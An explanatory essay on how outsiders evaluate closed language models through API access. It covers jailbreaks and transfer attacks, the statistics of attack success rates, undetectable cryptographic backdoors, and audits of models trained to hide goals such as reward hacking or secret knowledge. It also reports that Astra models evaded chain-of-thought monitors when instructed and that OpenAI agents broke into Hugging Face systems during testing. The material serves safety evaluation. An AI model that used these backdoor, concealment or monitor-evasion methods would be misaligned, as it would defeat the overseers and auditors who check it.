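# Evaluating closed language models through input-output access, and the use of transfer attacks to probe them

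## What can an outside evaluator see of a closed language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, examine its internal workings and alter it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Others can use it only through a service, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts to the provider's servers and receive replies.

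Researchers, regulators and customers want to know whether closed models are safe, but most outsiders who try to find out work with the same access as any paying customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent checks on the leading AI companies, observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers can often only interact with the finished product, whereas a developer's own teams may have access to the model's internals and training pipeline.

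### One prompt on its way through the system

An API call reaches a deployed system, which consists of the model and the instructions, filters, routing and settings around it. Suppose a developer has trained its model never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a tester with an API account asks it who the murderer is in a well-known one.

Software first adds other text to the question. The conversation opens with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. API users normally write the system prompt themselves, so they know what it says, but the provider may add text too. In an early version of its published rules for model behaviour, for example, OpenAI (2024) reserved one message role, "platform", for messages that it inserts itself. In a provider's own chat app, the provider writes the system prompt. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* gives one version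 of the core prompt behind its apps, but only some chats use that version, and updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. Someone testing the app and someone testing the API may therefore be testing models that have the same name but different instructions.

An input filter may check the question next. Such filters are typically classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and they run separately from the model. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. The tester sees no sign of this check when a question passes. When the system flags a request for further checks, the reply may come late or not at all, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests, and those that continue past a deadline, usually seven days, lose access to the model. Safety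 testers send such requests as part of their work, so the filter can end a study.

A model computes activations, the intermediate values between input and output, but an ordinary API user sees none of them. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a text in which they reason towards the answer before giving it. When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, the software developer Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers pay for these reasoning tokens without seeing them. OpenAI still withholds the raw text. Its API returns the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw text from its models either. Anthropic's newer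 models return no reasoning at all unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. A tester who wants to know why the model withheld the murderer's name can therefore read, at most, a summary of its reasoning.

An output filter may check the answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check both inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and says that they sometimes block legitimate requests. A block can cut off a reply mid-sentence, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises customers to discard the fragment. OpenAI also warns that an error may interrupt a reply partway through.

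What finally reaches the tester is some text and a few labels, and the labels differ from provider to provider. Anthropic marks a refusal by its classifiers as a refusal and usually names the policy area, though that field can be empty. A reply that the model finished by itself carries an ordinary end-of-turn label, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. A refusal in the model's own words presumably carries it too, so a tester can often tell filter and model apart. Google's Gemini API gives less to go on in one respect: Google's *Safety settings* lists an error code, "safety", that covers a blocked question and a blocked answer alike, and the blocked content does not come back. (Some other codes there do apply only to the input, and Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its cloud service, has a separate field for rejected prompts.)

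If the murderer's name does not appear, the input filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined to answer, the output filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may never have learned who the murderer is.

### The vocabulary of an attack

The tester may now try to get the murderer's name anyway. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In this example, it is any wording that gets the model to name the murderer. The closed model under test is the target model. In a direct attack, the tester works on the target, for instance by querying it repeatedly and adjusting the prompt based on its replies. In a transfer attack, the tester develops the prompt on a surrogate model, an accessible model that also refuses to reveal the endings of novels, and sends the finished prompt to the target without further adaptation.

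A person, a fixed rule or another model must judge which replies count as successes. The judge needs a policy for awkward cases, such as a reply that names the wrong character, or one that declines but adds that the reader should keep an eye on the doctor. Some developers aim for replies between refusal and compliance. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on what it calls safe completions, which offer as much help as its safety rules allow, and reports that they did better than refusal-based training on both safety and helpfulness. A judge limited to the labels "refused" and "complied" will classify such replies badly.

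The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. Suppose the tester picks 50 novels and makes ten attempts on each, 500 in all, and the judge finds the murderer named in 15 replies, which concern six different novels. The ASR is 15/500, or 3%, if counted by attempts and 6/50, or 12%, if counted by goals. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of four, so readers need to know which definition a study used.

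### Levels of access

What a tester can do, including how they can attack, depends on how much of the system they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard classification of access levels, adapted from software testing.

With black-box access, an evaluator can design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities from which it draws its next token. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and allows them to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. (A gradient measures how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective changes.) Casper and colleagues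 also describe *de facto* white-box access, where an evaluator can run any computation on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access gives an evaluator information about the system, such as its source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. It can accompany any kind of access to the model itself, and the amount of information varies widely. A model card, the short description a developer publishes with a model, provides relatively little.

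| What the tester has | Least access needed | Techniques that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Black-box | Fixed test sets; attacks written by hand; transfer attacks; gradient-free search, in which a program varies the prompt by trial and error |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Searches that use the probabilities as a guide |
| Gradients, weights, activations, fine-tuning | De facto white-box | Gradient-based attacks and hybrids of these with other kinds; latent-space attacks, which alter the model's internal representations instead of the text; study of the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
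| Information about development and deployment | Outside-the-box | Review of methods, data and source code; tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

A transfer attack is unusual in the top row because it needs only queries to the target, yet the tester can build it with gradients from the surrogate. For this reason, Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. The rows are also less distinct in commercial products, since OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an API while keeping the weights private.

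The classification predates o1 by some months, and hidden reasoning doesn't fit it well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows for black-box testers who sometimes see chains of thought. Under the 2024 definitions, a raw chain of thought looks more like limited internal information, which would make the access grey-box, and a summary by a second model has no obvious place. The two works also disagree about latent-space attacks, which the 2026 work lists as a benefit of grey-box access. A list of what the tester could see and do is therefore more informative than the name of an access level. Casper and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data or computing power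 may make an important audit possible even where a company refuses to open its model.

### The case against relying on queries alone

Casper and colleagues' most basic complaint about black-box tests is that the results depend on which inputs the tester thinks of. Nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible prompts, so testers guess which ones are relevant. A tester who asks only about English detective novels will give full marks to a model that keeps their endings secret but reveals the ending of every Japanese one. Ordinary test sets miss jailbreaks for this reason, as well as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. A developer who knows the test can make the problem worse by correcting the answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

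The tester also cannot study the parts of the system separately. This has become less of a problem since 2024, because labels such as Anthropic's now often show that a classifier stopped a request. Google also lets customers turn off its adjustable filters, which are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. But its built-in protections against the most serious harms stay on, and a label that identifies the filter does not show what the model would have answered without it.

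Evaluators who can only query a model also have trouble explaining its outputs. A tester can change one part of a prompt and watch whether the reply changes, but such methods often fail to identify which features of the input caused the output. Asking the model is also unreliable, since the justifications language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of pandering to a user's opinions. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for signs of it. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If no classifier could, this would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

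Lastly, an evaluator who finds a fault through queries does not learn its cause. The main remedy available is to train the model on the bad examples, which may suppress the symptom without removing the cause. The paper cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models.

These criticisms come from a review of other people's research, written to argue for deeper access. The review also concedes that some black-box attacks on language models rival white-box ones, and that handwritten prompts are among the most effective attacks. The criticisms matter most when a tester has found no faults and wants to call the model safe, and much less when the tester has found one, because a reply can be recognized as harmful without knowing what caused it.

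### Capability, propensity and safeguards

"Is it safe?" can mean at least three things. An evaluator may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold against someone determined to get round them. In the detective novel example, the evaluator would test whether the model can identify the murderer, whether it gives away the name when a reader only asks for a recommendation, and whether a person who wants the name can extract it.

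A test designed for one of these can mislead about another. Developers often switch safeguards off to measure capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had done this as part of its testing procedure when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents were capable of the attack, but the deployed system would have stopped them. However, this is the developer's own retrospective judgement, and an API customer cannot rerun the test with the safeguards off.

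Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their chain of thought when evaluators instructed them to. But its alignment evaluations overall found Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Propensity needs its own tests because a model can do harm without a malicious user, and OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate pathway to damage from cyberattacks.

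An API gives the most direct view of the safeguards, since an outside attacker meets the same system as the tester. For capability, testing gives only a lower bound. A refusal can hide what the model knows, and when a prompt fails to draw out an ability, the ability may be missing or the prompt may be weak. For this reason, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that black-box results are sensitive to the tester's choice of technique. Token probabilities would help evaluators measure both capability and propensity, because they could read off how likely a given output is instead of sampling replies one by one. Without them, evaluators have to estimate propensity by counting failures, and they can easily miss rare ones. If a model spoils an ending in one of every ten thousand ordinary conversations, a tester who holds three hundred will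 nearly always see no failures.

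## What can a finite number of queries prove?

If a model reveals a spoiler in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, the chance that 300 independent conversations contain none is 0.9999^300, or about 97%. A model that never reveals spoilers would also produce 300 clean conversations, so this result barely helps a tester distinguish the two models.

A single spoiler would prove that the deployed system can give away an ending, even if every later reply were clean. Clean replies can't prove that the system never gives one away, because the next query might produce a spoiler, but they can support an upper bound on how often it does.

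### The arithmetic of a clean result

Let ε be the probability that one query produces the failure, and let m be the number of queries. The miss probability, the chance that the failure never appears, is

(1 − ε)^m

A tester who accepts a miss probability of at most η needs enough queries that (1 − ε)^m ≤ η. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), it is enough that e^(−εm) ≤ η, and taking logarithms gives

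m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so a one-in-10,000 failure takes about 30,000 queries. Dividing ln(1/η) by the failure rate gives 29,958, slightly more than the exact answer of 29,956. The first failure takes 10,000 queries on average, but a tester who stops there has a 37% chance of missing it.

The same formula can be used in reverse to bound the failure rate of a model that passes every test. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. With a failure rate of 0.57%, this would happen only 5% of the time, and with any higher rate it would happen less often. The tester can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%, a shortcut known as the rule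 of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical studies in 1983. The bound is loose for a popular service, because a system that receives a million similar prompts a day could satisfy it and still fail more than 5,000 times a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated such figures for a range of failure rates. The largest of the eight public test suites in that analysis has 2,100 items.

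| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Chance that 2,100 all pass | Chance that 100,000 all pass | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

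Existing test suites are thus large enough to catch common failures but far too small to catch rare ones. For some harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, even a rare failure may be unacceptable.

Observing one failure leaves the failure rate very uncertain. A single failure in 520 prompts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with rates from about one in 20,000 to about one in 90. If the tester searched for a prompt that fails, even that range is unjustified. Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that finding an input that produces a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs.

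The tester should also reproduce the failure, since judges make mistakes. Kaur estimates that if only one in a hundred false alarms would survive this check, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by about 100. A test that finds no failure leaves those odds nearly unchanged.

### What counts as one query

All of these figures assume independent queries with the same chance of failure. But test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Clustering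 certainly makes a test with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, and therefore less informative.

It also matters whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can work out the share of prompts with at least one harmful response, but not the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users.

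The two shares can differ greatly, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, and the model always choosing its most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

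False alarms by the judge inflate such figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through these errors alone. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its replies. Even allowing for some false alarms, a tester who sends each prompt once is likely to miss failures on many prompts.

### How much evidence a clean result carries

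A regulator may want to know how far a clean result should change their mind about a model. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let p_u be the failure rate of an unsafe model and p_s the rate of an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

and the regulator multiplies their prior odds that the model is unsafe by this number. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds where they were.

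A regulator might consider failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely before testing a model. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, which reduces the probability of the higher rate to 44%. One failure among the 520 would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise that probability to 61%. Neither shift from 50% is large enough to change many decisions.

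The effect is small partly because the two rates are close. But even if we compared the 0.1% model with one that never fails, the ratio would only fall to 0.59. The same 520 prompts provide much stronger evidence against a worse model. With rates of 1% and 0.05%, the ratio is about 0.007, which nearly rules out the higher rate. The strength of a clean result as evidence therefore depends on which failure rates we compare.

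Kaur also calculates when a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure. Write r for the ratio of the safe rate to the unsafe rate p, so that r is a half in the example of 0.05% and 0.1%. On a logarithmic scale, a clean run of n prompts contributes about np(1 − r) in favour of the safer model. Replacing one clean reply by a failure adds ln(1/r) against it, which leaves ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two results carry equal weight when

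p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts this is 0.133%, or one in 750. Above that rate, Kaur concludes, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence.

In 520 prompts, a tester should expect about five failures at an unsafe rate of 1%, and between two and three at the safe rate of 0.5%. A single failure therefore fits the safe rate better, so it is evidence in the model's favour, though weaker evidence than a run with no failures. If the safe rate is kept at half the unsafe rate, a single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. Within that range, a run with no failures is stronger evidence for the model than a single failure is against it only when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%.

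How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. With r at a half, that takes 915 prompts for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Someone who could run more prompts could test for lower rates, but each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many prompts.

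A better way to gain evidence is to use a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure draws harm out of an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so with a safe one. When the procedure fails to draw out harm, the result carries

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Kaur terms this quantity per-trial discrimination. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones yields 3.17 bits from one failed attempt. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to match that in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%.

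If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time both against models that keep a novel's ending secret and against models that don't, it gives no evidence about which kind a model is. Suppose a prompt asks for a list of the novel's characters, and the judge counts a success whenever the murderer's name appears. The prompt will succeed against almost any model, whether or not it keeps endings secret. A high attack success rate (ASR) is therefore weak evidence by itself, and comparing ASRs between models raises separate problems.

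Testers can easily overstate the number of trials. An expert who sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one in light of the last reply has run one trial, because the probes depend on each other. A second trial would require the expert to start again, or someone else to probe the model without seeing the first results. To measure q₁, testers also need a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do on them. Estimating q₀ is even harder. The percentages in Kaur's examples are illustrations, not measurements of any real attack.

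A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The collection samples ordinary conversations, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But unless the tester has reason to think the test prompts resemble users' prompts, a model that never fails the test could still fail at any rate on users' prompts.

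### Triggers outside the test

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies this last problem. It considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. Test prompts contain a trigger with probability ε, and user prompts contain one with a larger probability δ. An ordinary example is a self-driving car that was tested mostly in dry weather but is used where it snows. L is the difference in expected harm between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

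A passive evaluator draws m test prompts at random, looks at the outputs and estimates the harm the model will do in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method of estimation the evaluator chooses, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either the safe model or the one with triggers. The proof starts from the fact that the true risks of the two models differ by δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the evaluator meets no trigger and has no way to tell which model is on the other end. Any estimate then falls on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the two models, and is off by at least half the gap. If the models are equally likely, this happens half the time, and half of a half gives the factor of one quarter.

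Suppose triggers appear in one in 10,000 test prompts but in half of all user prompts, and that they always cause the maximum harm. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 1,000 queries, the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or 0.113, when the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. The actual error can be well above this lower bound. An evaluator who has seen no trigger, and has no other grounds for a guess, will be off by 0.25 on average whichever number between 0 and 0.5 they report. After 30,000 queries the lower bound drops to about 0.006, because the evaluator will very probably have seen a trigger by then. The danger arises because triggers are much rarer in testing than in use, and more queries of the same kind reduce it as the probability of missing every trigger falls.

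An adaptive evaluator can choose each prompt in light of earlier replies, as real attackers do. Srivastava's bound for this case is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, the adaptive bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every new prompt has the same chance ε of containing one, however the tester chooses it. But users also meet a trigger with an average probability of only ε. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can search efficiently for a fault with no pattern, which does correspondingly little harm, but it leaves open whether a fault that is common in use can escape an adaptive tester.

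Srivastava uses a tool from cryptography, the trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. A random test prompt almost never has this property, but whoever holds the trapdoor can construct every deployment prompt to have it, so δ is 1. An evaluator with realistic computing power would do only negligibly better than chance at telling the model from a safe one.

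The result holds only if the evaluator cannot compute the function forwards. An evaluator who could would only need to pick any second part and compute the matching first part to have a trigger, as Srivastava acknowledges. The proof also has a gap, because a function can be hard to reverse in general and still have a few obvious matching pairs. In textbook RSA, a well-known function of this type, the number 1 maps to itself whatever the key, so an evaluator could try 1 for both parts. A more carefully chosen function would avoid this, but the proof does not use one.

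An earlier construction avoids this weakness. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The company wants to sell customers a trick that gets any application approved, so it builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The program treats one part of every application as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. A customer who knows the trick only has to change a few insignificant digits, for instance in the loan amount.

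Signature schemes are designed so that nobody without the secret key can produce even one valid signature, including someone who has seen many others. It follows that no feasible number of queries will turn up an input on which the program with the backdoor differs from the original. Even reading the program's weights does not help anyone find such an input, though a reader might notice the signature check itself, which the researchers did not try to hide. For two simple types of network they went further and made the backdoored version indistinguishable from an honest one even to a reader with the weights and training data. (Srivastava describes these backdoors as using pseudorandom functions, but the construction that works for any model uses signatures.)

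Both cryptographic results rest on standard but unproven assumptions, and both require someone to build the fault on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues write about classifiers and a dishonest trainer. A customer who suspects the developer of a closed model of planting a backdoor cannot rule it out with queries. The theorems give no reason to believe that ordinary training produces faults of this kind, and Srivastava states that the bounds apply to worst-case models, not typical ones. Experiments in which researchers plant a fault and others look for it can measure how well auditors find less perfectly hidden faults.

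The two 2026 papers are also single-author preprints. That matters little for Kaur, who describes the underlying mathematics as elementary and dates it to 1983. Srivastava's passive bound follows from a standard argument with steps that are easy to check, but other parts of Srivastava's paper need more caution. The proof of a theorem about white-box testing contains an abandoned calculation followed by its correction. An extension of the adaptive bound to triggers that only partly change the output gives zero in the case where it should reproduce the original result.

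Real weaknesses also seem easier to find through queries than an ideal trigger. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. The estimated chance of a harmful reply often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B went from about one in eight million to 28%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, but a tester who tries many has a much better chance of finding a weakness than the worst-case theorems suggest.

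### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The counting formulas treat every clean reply alike, even though the model may have been close to complying with one prompt and far from complying with another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They use each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour.

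Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have larger ones, so the highest probability in a batch tends to rise as the batch grows. To forecast this rise, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a test set and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. This means the forecast value of −ln p for the query with the highest probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

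Suppose −ln p is 20 for the worst of 100 queries and 10 for the worst of 1,000. Extending the line gives 5 for the worst of 10,000 and 2.5 for the worst of 100,000. The worst query's p therefore rises from two in a billion to one in 22,000, then to 0.7% and 8%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see only refusals, but the extrapolation would still give grounds for a warning.

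Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

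This answers part of the case against black-box testing, but most of the experiments needed more than black-box access. To measure very small probabilities efficiently, the researchers chose a specific harmful answer in advance and read off the probability that the model would give it. An evaluator can do this only if the interface returns probabilities for text the evaluator chooses. In a variant, the researchers measured the probability of a single revealing keyword, which also assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Both measures are stand-ins for the probability that the model gives harmful information, because it can express the same information in many ways.

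An evaluator who sees only replies has to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But the researchers included only substances for which the highest probability among 100 queries was below one half, and 100 replies are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million. If every reply to every query is a refusal, all the estimates are zero and there is no line to fit. Black-box forecasting works for failures that have begun to appear under repeated sampling, which are also easier to find without it.

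The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kind of queries as the tester. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break that assumption. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas a popular service may receive billions of queries.

With access to the weights, evaluators can measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that fails often, sampled from it, and weighted each failure by how much less likely the original model was to give the same reply. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply in one of ten attempts and the original in one of 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times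 fewer samples than plain repetition. Yang and colleagues altered the weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only on two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters.

Importance sampling can also search over inputs instead of replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it this way to estimate how often random prompts lead a small model to a particular next token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such a search often finds no prompt that produces the output, so the estimate is zero. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method might not need the weights. It would still need the model's token probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of its replies.

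## What do auditors miss when they can only ask questions?

Researchers measure how often auditors miss a fault by training one into a model and asking auditors who know nothing about it to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do for an ordinary commercial model.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score from whatever grades the model's answers without doing the job properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams of human auditors found it. But human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Several later experiments therefore use a language model as the auditor.

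### Secrets that the right question brings out

One of the simplest faults to plant in a model is knowledge that it uses but denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of such models. The first gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but refuses to explain it. The third gives hints about a secret word in a guessing game but never says the word.

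The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the best techniques were black-box ones. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. Both found the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. (The result for the instruction is the more impressive one, since a coin toss gets the gender right half the time.)

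White-box techniques, which read words or concepts from the model's activations, also improved the auditor's guesses about gender and the instruction, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. On ordinary questions, where the model did use the secret to answer, reading the activations helped considerably in most settings. Almost nothing worked on the secret word when the prompts asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that word, but combining techniques notably improved the success rate.

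Small changes in how researchers plant a secret can change which kind of access looks better. In an earlier draft of the same study, the word and gender models trained only on examples related to their secrets. This affected the activations so strongly that the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the word model. The white-box advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat.

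The two successful techniques, beginning the model's reply and having the model continue the user's message, count as black-box because they need only text input and output. But an API customer can use the first only if the provider allows it, and the second is not a standard API feature. The over-90% figure therefore doesn't apply to a tester who can only send ordinary messages.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used the same ability to begin a reply in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, where they tried to list every subject a model refuses to discuss. Their program gets the model to start listing such subjects, checks whether it really refuses each one, and uses the confirmed ones as starting points for further searches. They tested it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data gave them an answer key of 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the program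 found 83% of the topics. Asking the model directly for a list found 77% with fewer prompts. Several of the topics that both methods missed were styles of request, such as sharing a dream with the model, rather than sensitive subjects.

Plain asking did much worse on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It missed refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the program found. Perplexity, an AI search company, had released a version of this model modified to remove the censorship, and had found none left when it tested that version with its own fixed set of questions. The program still drew out refusals from a compressed copy of the modified model. Rager and colleagues also ran the program on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model whose API let customers write the start of the model's reply. That search produced a list of topics, but there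 is no answer key to check it against, so nobody can tell how many it missed.

### Faults that nobody has described

An auditor's task is much easier if they already know what kind of thing a model is hiding, such as the user's gender. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't tell their auditor what to look for. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations. The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all, varying how they planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess to it.

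The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it investigated a model and then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It did 16 runs for each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it requires beyond ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
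| Model writes the user's messages, with a helper | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Auditor begins the model's reply, with a helper | Permission to write part of the reply | 51.6% |
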